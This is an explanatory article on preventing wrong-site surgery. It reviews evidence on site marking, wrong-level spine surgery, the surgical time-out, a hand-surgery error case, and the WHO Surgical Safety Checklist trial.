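Surgeons' memories are not a strong reason to have them mark the site instead of nurses. In *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery*, Rohrmeier, Al-Masry and colleagues (2022) describe a study in which Pikkel and colleagues asked ten eye surgeons before each operation which eye they were about to treat. The surgeons were right 73 per cent of the time from the patient's name and 83 per cent on seeing the patient. Marking from memory is therefore a poor check, though having to mark the site gives the surgeon an occasion to look at the records again. Nurses can mark the site just as well. The hospital may then lose the surgeon's visit on the day, but it could keep that by having the surgeon confirm the nurse's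 mark with the patient.

Knight and Aucar studied another way to divide the work, which Rohrmeier and colleagues also described. When discussing the operation, patients helped mark the site on a diagram and signed it. Operating room nurses later copied the mark onto the skin. One patient in more than 112,500 had an operation on the wrong side. This study also had no comparison group. Asking patients to mark their own bodies worked less well, because a third did not do it.

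### How marks fail

An X can mean "cut here" or "not here". Both uses were common in the 1990s, so a surgeon who moved between hospitals might have misread the mark. Writing "No" on the healthy limb, as the Tampa hospital did after the King case, carries a similar risk, because anyone who expects the mark on the operative side may see ink and proceed. Stahel and colleagues now consider this practice obsolete. They recommend a word such as "YES" with the surgeon's initials, unless the initials are N.O., which could be read as "no".

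Stahel and colleagues photographed a patient at their Denver hospital whose forearm had been marked three times. An intern wrote on the dressing, which came off before surgery. A resident then wrote on the skin with an ordinary pen, and the ink washed off when staff cleaned the arm. The senior surgeon's mark, in permanent ink, stayed on. Some surgeons worry that the pen will infect the wound, but the studies that Stahel and colleagues cite found no increase in infections, even with pens that were not sterile.

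Permanent ink can transfer to other skin before it dries. The American evidence review mentions patients who crossed their legs and printed an identical mark on the other knee. Permanent marks also outlast the operation, so a patient with several fractures may arrive for her next operation with the previous surgeon's initials still on her skin.

A site mark doesn't help the surgeon if the drapes cover it. *Surgeon or nurse should mark the operative site* describes a patient whom staff turned onto his stomach, which put the wrong heel on the side where the surgeon expected to operate. The drapes hid the signature, and the surgeon operated on the wrong foot. Relias Media's *Confirm correct site, then apply your John Hancock* advises surgeons never to assume that the signature is under the drapes, and to stop if they cannot see it.

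Marks can also be too vague. Stahel and colleagues describe surgeons who marked the correct knee but released the ligament on the wrong side of it, or marked the correct hand but fused the wrong finger joint. A mark copied from a faulty consent form repeats the form's error.

Occasionally the mark itself misleads the surgeon. *CORESS Feedback*, a British collection of confidential reports from surgeons, describes a trainee who began an incision on a child, mistakenly believing the operation was an epigastric (upper abdominal) hernia repair. The team had done the checklists, and the reviewers found that the site mark had been distracting.

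### Finding the right vertebra

Skin marks work worst on the spine because neighbouring vertebrae look much alike and lie well below the skin. Most people have 7 vertebrae in the neck (C1 to C7), 12 in the chest (T1 to T12) and 5 in the lower back (L1 to L5). Ink can show the region and the side but cannot reliably show which vertebra needs surgery. In its rule, the Joint Commission mentions marking the general region on the skin and says that surgeons "may" use imaging during the operation to find the exact vertebra.

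AMC PSO's *Wrong Level Spine Surgery* (2018), guidance from an American patient safety organisation, describes how surgeons mark the correct level of the spine. The surgeon first marks the skin. During the operation, the surgeon places a metal object near the intended level, takes an X-ray that shows it, and counts along the spine from a recognisable bone, such as the sacrum. Once the count has confirmed the level, the surgeon makes a reference mark inside the wound and counts from that. The mark normally stays there for the rest of the operation.

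Counting vertebrae can give the wrong level when the patient has an unusual spine. *Unusual spine anatomy contributing to wrong level spine surgery* (Lindley, Botolin and colleagues, 2011) describes a man the team treated after surgeons elsewhere had operated at the wrong level of his thoracic spine. He had ribs on C7, the lowest neck vertebra, and lacked a pair of ribs further down. When the team counted down from the first vertebra with ribs, they mistook C7 for T1, so every number was one too high. Counting up from the bottom gave the same wrong result, because the extra pair and the missing pair left him with the usual 12 pairs. The team found the diseased level only by using the scar from the previous operation as a landmark.

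Other variations can also lead a surgeon to the wrong level. *Rate of presence of 11 thoracic vertebrae and 6 lumbar vertebrae* found what looked like a sixth lumbar vertebra in about 5.5 per cent of healthy Chinese volunteers. The researchers' hospital had recorded one wrong-level operation in more than 5,000 over ten years. The surgeon meant to operate between L5 and the sacrum but opened the gap below an unexpected L6.

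*Incidence of numerical variants and transitional lumbosacral vertebrae on whole-spine MRI* cites several authors who regard counting down from the top of the neck as the only reliable way to number the vertebrae. This requires a whole-spine scan, but a patient with lower back pain may have had only the lower back scanned.

A surgeon can also count the vertebrae correctly and still operate on the wrong level. The surgeon may identify L4 on the X-ray before cutting, then drift upwards or downwards while working through the muscle to the bone. *The 'nightmare' of wrong level in spine surgery* gives this as a reason not to rely on the time-out, which ends before the drift begins. *Preventing Wrong-Level Spine Surgery* (2025), a review, concludes that X-rays during surgery are necessary but not sufficient, since many errors happen after the image is taken. It proposes a separate time-out to confirm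 the level, but rates the evidence for all the preventive methods as low-quality.

Surveys suggest that a large share of spine surgeons operate at the wrong level of the spine at least once. Jhawar and colleagues (2007) received replies from 138 American neurosurgeons. Of those in practice for more than five years, 35 per cent admitted to a wrong-level operation on the lower back, and 25 per cent of all respondents had cut into the wrong side of a patient's head. Orthopedics This Week gives the study's estimated rates of wrong-level surgery as 0.13 per cent of disc removals in the lower back, about 1 in 770, and 0.076 per cent in the neck.

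Mody and colleagues (2008) surveyed 415 spine surgeons, of whom 207 had operated at the wrong level. *Anatomical Variations That Can Lead to Spine Surgery at The Wrong Level* reports their total as 418 cases in 1.3 million operations, or roughly 1 in 3,100. This rate is consistent with half the surgeons having made the error, because they averaged more than 3,000 operations each. But it is about a quarter of Jhawar's figure for the lower back. Both teams relied on surgeons to remember their mistakes and estimate how many operations they had done, so neither figure is precise. According to Orthopedics This Week, surgeons probably underreported.

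Later surveys found similar proportions but had poor response rates. Healio's *Many factors can lead to wrong-level spinal surgery, but most are preventable* (2014) reported that 68 per cent of respondents had exposed or operated on the wrong level, but only 173 of more than 2,300 surgeons had replied. For *Intraoperative practices to prevent wrong-level spine surgery* (2022), Naqvi, Magill and Anjarwalla received replies from 105 of 383 British spine surgeons. Of the 61 who answered whether they had been involved in a wrong-level operation, directly or indirectly, 29 said they had. If none of the other 44 had been, the share would fall from 48 to 28 per cent.

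In the British survey, 60 per cent of surgeons checked the level before the incision, but only 38 per cent checked again after it, before removing bone or disc or inserting screws. The first check cannot detect whether the surgeon later drifts to a different level. Naqvi and colleagues therefore propose a pause after the surgeon has exposed the spine, in which the surgeon, anaesthetist and radiographer look at the image together.

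*Road map to a successful protocol for reducing wrong level spinal surgeries* describes how the Cleveland Clinic has gone further, tightening its rules over ten years. From 2013 the clinic required two markers that could not move, and from 2014 an X-ray with the markers and retractors in place. In 2015 it had trainees verify the level by answering open questions. In 2018 it required a second senior surgeon to read the X-ray independently and tell the operating surgeon which level it showed. Later that year it gave this task to a radiologist elsewhere, who checks the image by phone and secure video in two to five minutes. This check is more independent than another look by the operating surgeon because the radiologist has not been working with the expectation of being at a particular level.

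### Teeth, skin and paired organs

A dentist cannot usefully write on a tooth but can mark it on an X-ray or a chart instead. Like other documents, these can be misread. An American dentist who reads "11" will usually think of the upper left canine, but in the international numbering system 11 is the upper right front tooth. A drawing that shows the tooth's position is safer than a number, provided the dentist can see the drawing while pulling the tooth.

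The site of a skin operation can be hard to identify because one mole can look much like another, and a biopsied spot may have healed by the time a surgeon comes to remove the rest of it. A photograph taken on the day of the biopsy can identify the spot if it includes a landmark, such as an ear, and shows which side of the body it is on. Rohrmeier and colleagues found that a black ink dot could be mistaken for a skin blemish, so they switched to green. When a patient had several skin tumours, they also recorded how many there were.

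A surgeon may reach a kidney or other paired organ through the midline or a natural opening, where a mark at the point of entry doesn't show which side to operate on. The 2009 revision called for a mark that showed the side. The current rule lists such operations, when done through a small puncture or a natural opening, among its examples of when the written alternative can be used. Stahel and colleagues recommend marking the abdomen or chest anyway, to keep the surgeon's attention on the correct side.

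*Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* notes that right-handed neurosurgeons usually approach the front of the neck from the right, whichever side the disease is on. A mark at the incision would then show where to cut but not which side to treat. In these operations, the team needs to display the scan and agree aloud on the side.

### A marking system for ear, nose and throat surgery

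Ear, nose and throat surgeons face these difficulties daily, because tonsils and vocal cords are out of sight. In an American survey cited by Rohrmeier and colleagues, fewer than half marked the site before sinus surgery. In more than 60 per cent of the operations that went wrong, the site was unmarked, but this is weak evidence for marking, since most surgeons in the survey did not mark the site.

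Rohrmeier and colleagues devised a marking system for a medium-sized German clinic. A doctor puts a thick green dot on the skin as near as possible to the organ and writes a standard abbreviation for the operation on one shoulder. "TE" stands for removing the tonsils and "TO" for trimming them, so staff can use the marks to catch a wrong procedure as well as a wrong side. The abbreviations are less precise for ears, where "OHR" covers several operations. The doctor makes the marks before the patient receives a sedative, and staff may not take an unmarked patient into the operating room.

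From February to July 2021, the researchers gave questionnaires to 248 patients. They also surveyed 12 surgeons and 27 other staff at the start and end of that period. They excluded another 27 patients, mostly emergencies, who had not been marked. All the staff found the system workable, and most surgeons needed less than a minute per patient. Among the patients, 96 per cent thought the marking useful, 76 per cent felt safer and 52 per cent were less afraid of the operation. Only 2 per cent said the mark had frightened them.

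These results show that people accepted the system. The researchers did not count errors or compare the clinic with one that did no marking, and they acknowledge that the system's effect on wrong-site surgery is unknown. Staff also knew they were being studied, which may have made their answers more favourable. For example, 11 of the 12 surgeons said they always explained the mark, while 77 per cent of patients said someone had explained its purpose in detail.

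The surgeons seem to have become less enthusiastic about marking. At the start, 11 of the 12 considered it very important for preventing wrong-side errors, compared with 9 after six months. The number of surgeons who checked for the mark before the operation fell from 10 to 8, while among the 27 other staff it rose from 23 to 26. With so few people, these changes could be due to chance. In both rounds, only 7 of the 12 surgeons said they looked for the mark just before cutting the skin.

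## The time-out before the incision

The time-out is the last step of the Universal Protocol and the team's last chance to notice a mistake before the incision. The patient is usually asleep by then, so the team must rely on the documents, the mark on the skin and what each member knows.

### What the rule requires

Under the Joint Commission's current rule, NPG.01.06.03, the team must hold the time-out immediately before the incision or the start of the invasive procedure. A designated member starts it, following the hospital's standard format. Everyone taking part from the beginning, including the surgeon and the technician, must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. If a different person will perform the patient's next procedure, the team holds another time-out before it. The hospital must document each time-out but decides how much to write down, so a single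 tick may be enough.

The rule does not require people to stop what they are doing or to look at the consent form or the site mark, and it does not specify what happens if somebody disagrees. Earlier versions were more explicit. The 2003 text, reproduced by Relias Media, called for a "fail-safe" mode, in which the procedure does not start until the team has resolved every question or concern. In a poster summarising the Universal Protocol, the Joint Commission asked all relevant members to "actively communicate". The current wording arguably implies that objections must be resolved, since a team with an unanswered objection has not agreed. ACHC, another American accreditor, states explicitly that the incision may follow only a successfully completed time-out and that any member of the team may raise a concern.

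Under the provision on repeat time-outs, a surgeon who operates on a patient's left hand and then on the right foot needs only one time-out, because the surgeon has not changed. Stahel and colleagues recommend a new time-out before every additional procedure, which seems wiser, since the team may still be thinking about the hand.

The same provision should cover a nerve block, because the anaesthetist performs one procedure and the surgeon the next. Teams often miss this time-out. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory counted 18 wrong-site leg procedures that began with an injection of local anaesthetic into the knee joint or foot, and in 13 of them nobody had done a proper time-out. A surgeon writing in *CORESS Feedback* described injecting local anaesthetic into the wrong side of a sedated patient before the time-out. The mark was out of view, and the surgeon took the patient's silence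 as reassurance. The surgeon believed that the team's earlier briefing, and an atmosphere in which people felt free to speak up, had prevented anything worse.

Stahel and colleagues prefer the patient to be awake for the time-out. She can then answer for herself, but the team will not yet have draped her, so the pause cannot catch someone later exposing the wrong leg. A hospital can pause again after draping to check for this, but that adds another interruption.

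### The same time-out done well and badly

Suppose the woman with the worn right knee is asleep, and someone has draped her left knee by mistake. The circulating nurse says, "Time-out. Everyone stop, please," and waits until the anaesthetist has put down a syringe and the technician has let go of the instruments. The anaesthetist reads the name and number from the patient's wristband while the nurse checks them against the consent form. The nurse then reads out "right total knee replacement" and asks what the mark on the skin is. The technician looks between the drapes and reports that there isn't one. The surgeon, who has not spoken yet, says they won't start and asks to see the other leg.

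In a badly run time-out, the surgeon holds out a hand for the scalpel and says, "Time-out. Knee replacement, left side, antibiotics are in. Everyone happy?" The anaesthetist, who is adjusting a pump, says, "Yep." The technician is counting swabs and doesn't answer. The nurse, who is on the phone about the next patient, ticks the box to record the time-out as complete. The surgeon then cuts into the left knee, which is the healthy one.

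When a team does the time-out well, each person reports something they have just looked at, so an error can show up as a conflict between reports. In a poor time-out, the surgeon gives the answer and the others only have to not object. Stopping work also helps expose errors, because a missing site mark or a colleague's hesitation is hard to overlook when everyone is looking at the patient and listening.

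A person also needs independent knowledge to disagree with the surgeon. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's recommended practices for a time-out therefore begin before the pause, with the circulating nurse verifying the patient's information on the way into the operating room.

Any member of the team can in principle stop the case, but staff are more likely to do so if the surgeon invites them to. The Joint Commission's *Make Time for a Time Out* (2022) describes a physician who told the team to stop the surgery if anyone saw anything wrong. Such an invitation takes a few seconds, and a nurse who then speaks up is doing what the surgeon asked.

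### Rank, haste and habit

Nurses often lack that invitation to speak up. AORN's *Anatomy of a Surgical Error* reports a 2010 survey of more than 6,500 nurses and nurse managers, 85 per cent of whom had been warned of a problem by a checklist or similar tool. Of those, 58 per cent had at some point felt unsafe speaking up or been unable to get others to listen. A corporate training firm led the survey and had some interest in finding that staff communicate badly. But Relias Media's *Communication issues lead to wrong site errors* describes a review of studies from 2004 to 2014 that also found team members who kept their doubts about a procedure to themselves, and others who spoke up to no effect.

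Rank also affects who can run the time-out. *Adjusting team involvement*, a study of Norwegian operating room nurses, cites earlier work in which nurses had taken on coordinating the checklist but found it hard because of the steep hierarchy in surgical teams. In some hospitals the surgeon starts the time-out instead, as *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports of the University Hospital of Basel. The team is then more likely to stop and listen, but it hears the surgeon's account before anyone else's.

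Haste, competing tasks and repetition all make people listen less carefully. Kooiker (2023) points out in *Three Tips for Communicating Effectively* that time-outs can become so routine that teams forget whether they have done one.

Toft and Mascie-Taylor called a more troubling version of this "involuntary automaticity". Toft and Gooderham, in *Involuntary automaticity*, compare it with skilled habits such as driving. A practised driver no longer thinks through every step, which frees her attention for other things, but she knows she is relying on habit. Staff who constantly do spoken double-checks can slip into a similar state without knowing it, especially when overworked, rushed or under stress. They believe they are concentrating, but they give each item only superficial attention and see what they expect to see. They may then be more confident in a mistake than if they had not checked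 at all.

Toft and Gooderham use the idea to argue that a manager should answer for a missed error if staff had warned that their working conditions invited such lapses and the manager did nothing. The idea is psychologically plausible, but it is hard to test because the people affected cannot report it while it is happening, and it is easy to invoke after any missed error. If it is right, telling staff to concentrate harder will do little, since they think they already are. Open prompts are more promising, as they are with patients, because nobody can read out the number on a wristband without looking at it.

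### How David Ring performed the wrong operation

*Case 34-2010* (Ring, Herndon and Meyer, New England Journal of Medicine, 2010) describes a wrong-procedure operation that Ring performed at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The patient was a 65-year-old woman whose left ring finger kept catching when she bent it. She needed a trigger finger release, a small operation to free the finger. Ring instead performed a carpal tunnel release, which cuts a ligament at the base of the palm to relieve pressure on a nerve.

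Ring had six operations that day, three larger and three small. Only two of the small ones were carpal tunnel releases, but he began the day thinking of all three that way. WHYY's *Anatomy of a medical mistake* reports that one of the carpal tunnel patients was terrified of the anaesthetic injection and came out of surgery distraught. Just before the last operation, a nurse called Ring back to her, and he found her crying and hyperventilating. He calmed her down and left resolved to make his next operation the best carpal tunnel release he had ever done.

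A few hours earlier he had examined the last patient's finger and gone through the consent with her. That was one of several defences that could have prevented the error:

| Defence | How it gave way |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own knowledge of the case | Ring had mentally filed the operation under "carpal tunnels", and the distressed patient reinforced the mistake |
| The nurse who had assessed the patient | Delays moved the operation to another room with different staff, so she was not there |
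| The site mark | The nurse had marked the wrist, as hospital policy allowed, and not the finger; the skin preparation then removed the ink |
| An interpreter | None was available for the patient, who spoke only Spanish, so Ring interpreted and his colleagues could not follow |
| The circulating nurse | She had to leave to fetch a missing tourniquet and fell behind with her other work |
| The time-out | It never took place, because the nurse mistook Ring's conversation with the patient in Spanish for it |
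| Nurses watching during the operation | The shift changed partway through, and the new team had to take over the case |

Ring noticed the mistake while doing the paperwork about 15 minutes after the operation. He told the staff, apologised to the patient and, with her agreement, performed the correct operation the same day. She had no lasting harm beyond an unnecessary incision, but she lost confidence in him and went elsewhere for her care. The hospital waived its charges and reached a settlement with her.

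Ring compares the case to slices of Swiss cheese, an image the psychologist James Reason popularised. Each defence has holes, and an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up. The seven defences in this case were less independent than a list suggests, so their failing together was less of a coincidence than the image can imply. The delay alone removed the nurse who knew the patient and put the team in a room without a tourniquet, and the missing tourniquet then distracted the second nurse. The delay may also have pushed the operation into the shift change.

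The hospital's policies had already weakened other defences. In *About My Error* (Ring), the surgeon says that the time-out policy did not require the whole team to stop, and that teams paused before cleaning and draping the patient. A mark on the wrist would also have been a poor warning even if the ink had survived, because the wrist is closer to the carpal tunnel incision than to the finger.

A time-out might still have failed if Ring had announced a carpal tunnel release and asked whether everyone agreed, because the nurse who knew otherwise had left. Reading the consent form aloud would very probably have exposed the error. Asking the patient what she had come for might also have exposed it, because she was having only a local anaesthetic. Ring did not ask her this, although he was talking to her in her own language.

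The mix-up was also more common than it sounds. In one set of Pennsylvania reports, 9 of 34 wrong-site hand procedures involved an incision for a carpal tunnel release when the patient needed a trigger finger release.

Massachusetts General afterwards began requiring surgeons to mark the site and stopped using alcohol-based skin preparations that can erase the mark. According to AORN's *Surgeon's Account of Botched Surgery Offers Lessons for Avoiding Errors*, the hospital also sent auditors to watch how teams carried out the Universal Protocol.

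### Recorded as done, or done attentively

Most of the data on time-outs concern whether they happened and whether everybody took part. It is hardest to determine whether anyone was paying attention.

Stahel, Sabel and colleagues (2010) studied the files of a Colorado malpractice insurer. According to MDedge's *Never Say Never*, these contained doctors' own reports of 27,370 adverse events, made between January 2002 and June 2008, including 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures. The researchers found that surgical teams had not done a time-out in 72 per cent of the wrong-site cases. Several of the researchers worked for the insurer or advised it.

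That figure invites the conclusion that surgeons were ignoring the rule, but the rule took effect only in July 2004. Clarke, one of the researchers, later described all the cases as coming from the era of standardised checklists, which overlooks the first 30 of the 77 months. Skeptical Scalpel (2010), in *Can Wrong-Site and Wrong-Patient Procedures Be Totally Eliminated?*, a surgeon's blog post, notes that the yearly counts barely changed over the period. If the cases were spread evenly, about 42 of the 107 happened before the rule. Suppose none of those 42 had a time-out. Since 77 of the 107 cases had none, the remaining 35 would come from the 65 cases after the rule:

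(77 − 42) / (107 − 42) = 35 / 65 ≈ 54%

So at least half of the wrong-site cases after July 2004 probably had no time-out, and the share is higher if some surgeons were already doing time-outs before they were required. This is still a serious failure. But these cases, like the Pennsylvania forms, were not compared with operations that went well, so they don't show how many errors a time-out would have prevented.

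Doctors in non-surgical fields, such as internists and family physicians, accounted for 14 of the 25 wrong-patient procedures and 29 of the 107 wrong-site procedures (American Medical News, 2010). These doctors are less likely to work with a full operating room team that expects a time-out.

Other errors go uncaught even when the team does pause. Stahel and colleagues note that a formal time-out failed to prevent wrong surgery in 31 cases in the Pennsylvania reports from 2004 to 2006. The record in each case would have shown that the time-out was done.

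Surveys of staff give some idea of what lies behind the tick. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, questioned 328 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses at four hospitals in Zhongshan, China, where time-outs have been compulsory since 2010:

| What staff reported | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| A time-out takes place at every operation | 45% |
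| Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse are all present for it | 39% |
| All three stop work for it | 31% |

The same people averaged 3.8 out of 5 on a short test about the time-out, so lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. The researchers recruited whoever was available in one city, so it is risky to generalise from the results. People also tend to overstate their compliance with compulsory rules, so the true shares may be lower.

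The length of a time-out is an imperfect measure of the team's attention. In *The surgical time-out*, Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) watched 60 heart surgery teams at two American hospitals and analysed 58 of them. The time-outs lasted between 14 and 127 seconds, with an average of 61. The teams had six to ten members, and the time-out was supposed to end with introductions, so 14 seconds cannot have left much time for checks. The observer did not record whether the teams covered each item.

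After each operation, the researchers asked staff how useful the time-out had been. Teams that took longer over the time-out tended to rate it more highly, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.35 when the researchers adjusted for differences between surgeons and hospitals. Much of the link therefore comes from some surgeons habitually running longer time-outs.

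They also counted how often the circulating nurse had to leave to fetch an instrument, a trip that a good time-out might have prevented. Nurses left less often in teams that valued the time-out (a correlation of −0.42), but in the full analysis the length of the time-out made no detectable difference. Perhaps teams that value the time-out use it better, whatever its length. Staff may also have rated the time-out more highly after a smooth operation, since they filled in the questionnaire at the end. Many of them took part in several operations, so the 58 teams shared members.

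Hospitals' own audits usually measure whether the time-out happened. AORN's *Go to the Well for Wellness* describes a hospital that used training to raise its compliance from 60 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, and then had no reported safety events for a year. The improvement in compliance is worthwhile, but a year without reported events is weak evidence that surgery became safer, because most hospitals go that long without a wrong-site operation anyway.

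Extra paperwork is an even weaker remedy. After a wrong-side operation in 2008, one hospital considered a form that staff, including the circulating nurse, would each sign to confirm the patient, procedure and side. A commenter quoted in Running Hospital's *Our learning process* (2008) called it a "bolt-on" and noted that nobody in the operating room had asked about the missing time-out. Staff who would not ask about that might also sign a form without checking the details.

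### Three ways to improve the pause

One proposal is for the surgeon to speak last. Once the surgeon has said "left knee", a technician who thought it was the right knee has to contradict the most senior person in the room, and may doubt her memory. If she speaks first, she only has to report what she sees. The order does not help if she learned the side from the surgeon an hour earlier, or if everyone relies on the same wrong operating list. It could also let a distracted surgeon say "agreed" without thinking, so the surgeon should state the procedure and site in full.

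The case for this order rests mainly on reasoning. The nearest practical example is the Minnesota Time Out, which emphasises that the surgeon must verify the details independently. AORN's *How these 3 wrong site surgeries could have been prevented* (2013) reports that Minnesota recorded 24 wrong events in the year to October 2011, a fall of more than 20 per cent. This implies at least 30 the year before, and a drop of that size could easily be chance.

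The case for reading from the consent form is stronger, because the team then relies on the document that defines the correct operation instead of on memory. This would probably have prevented the wrong incision on Ring's patient. It fails when the form is wrong, as in the Pennsylvania hernia case, so somebody should also check the scan or the surgeon's clinic note.

Some evidence suggests that reading prompts helps teams cover the whole list. *Increasing Completion Rate and Benefits of Checklists* compared 80 time-outs at an academic hospital. The surgeon ran some from memory or a wall poster and others with the items displayed on smart glasses, which improved completion. But a surgeon can read "confirm site" from a screen and still confirm the wrong one, so displaying the questions does not replace reading the patient's own form.

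Stahel and colleagues argue that adding items such as antibiotics and the prevention of blood clots to the time-out distracts the team from checking the patient, procedure and site. However, *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a before-and-after study in three Swiss hospitals, found that time-outs improved when teams also began to hold short briefings during operations. Extra pauses therefore need not tire the team, but the study does not show how many items a single pause can hold. Putting patient, procedure and site first would at least ensure that the team reaches them while people are still listening.

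The most forceful remedy is to withhold the scalpel until the time-out is complete. This is a forcing function, a design that blocks the next step until a condition is met. Ring told AORN that Massachusetts General now works this way: "You don't get the knife until the time out is completed and everyone agrees." It works well against forgetting, since the surgeon cannot start by accident. In Ring's own case, it would have worked only if the technician holding the knife had insisted on hearing the time-out instead of accepting the nurse's word that it had already happened.

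Withholding the scalpel until the time-out is done also depends on a junior technician being willing to refuse a senior colleague, so hospital leaders have to back the technician in advance. The practice does not prevent a wrong-site injection given before the scalpel is needed, unless the hospital applies the same rule to needles. It also cannot make anyone pay attention, because a team can get the scalpel by reciting the words of the time-out without checking the details.

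Like the Swiss study of nurses' marking, trials of such measures struggle to show an effect because the errors are so rare. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* reviewed 487 operations that used a new safety system. At the rates it cites, between 0.09 and 4.5 errors per 10,000 procedures, the same number of operations without the system would produce at most about 0.2 errors on average. A study that small can still count near misses or show whether staff will use a device.

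## The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist and what it changed

The WHO checklist makes the time-out the second of three spoken pauses. WHO designed the checklist to reduce deaths and complications from surgery in general, and researchers have mostly judged it by those outcomes.

### The 19 items

The sign in takes place before the anaesthetic and the time-out, with at least a nurse and an anaesthetist present. The sign out takes place before the patient leaves the operating room. The table sorts the items in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) by whether they concern the patient's identity, the site, the procedure or consent.

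| Pause | Patient, site, procedure and consent | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | The patient has confirmed who she is, the site, the procedure and her consent; the site has a mark, or needs none | A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working; the team knows of any allergies; staff have assessed her airway and the risk that she will inhale stomach contents; drips and fluids are ready if she may lose half a litre of blood |
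| Time-out | The team confirms the patient, site and procedure; the essential images are on display and belong to this patient | Everyone has given their name and role; the surgeon describes the critical steps, likely length and blood loss; the anaesthetist raises any concerns; the nurses confirm sterility and equipment; the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, or doesn't need them |
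| Sign out | The nurse reads out the name of the procedure as recorded; any tissue samples carry the right label and name | The counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete; staff report faulty equipment; the team discusses the patient's recovery |

The table has 18 entries because the researchers' summary leaves out a general check of the anaesthetic equipment and drugs, which has its own box on the printed form.

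Only four items can prevent wrong surgery on the woman with the worn right knee, two in the sign in and two in the time-out. The sign in is the last check she can take part in. The box is for whether she *has* confirmed the details, so a nurse could tick it based on an earlier conversation on the ward. Asking her again with an open question would make it a fresh check.

Reading out the name of the procedure at sign out comes too late to prevent a wrong operation, but it might reveal one while the patient is still in the room. Sign out could have caught Ring's mistake before he noticed it himself, but only if someone had compared the recorded name with the consent form, because "carpal tunnel release" accurately described the operation he had performed.

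### A short list, read aloud

The checklist fits on one page and takes only a few minutes to complete, according to the Harvard School of Public Health (2009), where several of the checklist's developers worked. Atul Gawande, the Boston surgeon who led the WHO project, said checklists should be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". A longer list could cover more dangers, but busy teams would be more likely to rush it. WHO also considered cost when choosing items, because it wanted poor hospitals to be able to use the list. Only the pulse oximeter and the antibiotics require much spending.

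Reading the items aloud, rather than having a nurse fill in a form alone, lets everyone in the room hear whether a colleague has done each step. Haynes and colleagues describe this as a deliberate part of the design. The introductions also give each person a reason to speak before anything has gone wrong, which may make it easier to speak up later.

Hospitals can adapt the list to their own routines. A Norwegian version has 20 items. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Younis, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) summarises a version that includes "stop before you block", a check against nerve blocks on the wrong side. Adaptation probably makes staff more willing to use the list, but two studies of "the checklist" may involve different lists as a result.

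The checklist and the Universal Protocol both cover the site mark and the time-out, but they have different aims. The Universal Protocol is meant to prevent wrong surgery, so its checks begin long before the patient reaches the operating room and end at the incision. The WHO checklist, which is meant to make the whole operation safer, runs from just before anaesthesia until the patient leaves the room. By the time it starts, a wrong booking may have spread to every document, and a hospital that relied on the checklist alone would have no organised way of finding the error earlier.

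### The study in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. Each hospital picked one to four operating rooms. The researchers first followed 3,733 patients aged 16 or over who had surgery other than heart surgery. They then told the lead investigator at each hospital where its care had fallen short, and the hospital introduced the checklist over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. After that, they followed another 3,955 patients in the same rooms. They tracked each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first.

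| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Any major complication, including death | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Infection of the surgical wound | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Pneumonia | 1.1% | 1.3% |

All the changes except the one in pneumonia were statistically significant. If the checklist had made no difference, chance would produce a gap in deaths at least this large about 3 times in 1,000. But there were few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. In the other four, it fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent.

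The checklist spread quickly. In the press release announcing the results, Gawande said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing it. Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes by then, and an American campaign had a target of 4,000 hospitals. WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Within about five years, almost 6,000 hospitals were using it or had expressed interest in it.

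### Could a checklist have halved deaths?

The study had no control group of similar hospitals that carried on without the checklist over the same months, so if care was improving anyway, the improvement would look like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues replied that they could not have assigned the checklist to only some operating rooms, because its influence would have spread to the others. They kept the study under a year to limit other changes, and noted that an American register of surgical outcomes showed no substantial change in 2007. This makes a background improvement less likely in Seattle, but it is weaker evidence about Manila or Ifakara.

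People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Data collectors watched the operations of 37.5 per cent of the patients, and Haynes and colleagues got the same results whether or not they adjusted for the observer's presence. Staff can feel scrutinised without an observer in the room, but they were studied in both phases, so this could explain the improvement only if they felt more scrutinised in the second. The feedback between the two phases is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because telling a hospital where its care falls short might improve that care without any checklist.

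The size of the effect is also surprising. The researchers recorded how often patients received six basic safety steps: an airway assessment, a pulse oximeter, enough drips when staff expected heavy bleeding, timely antibiotics, a spoken confirmation of identity and site, and a sponge count. Complications did not fall most where these steps became more common, though they should have if the checklist worked by making teams do such things.

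| Hospital | Received all six steps, before and after | Had a complication, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% → 94% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% → 55% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% → 51% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% → 64% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% → 18% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% → 52% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

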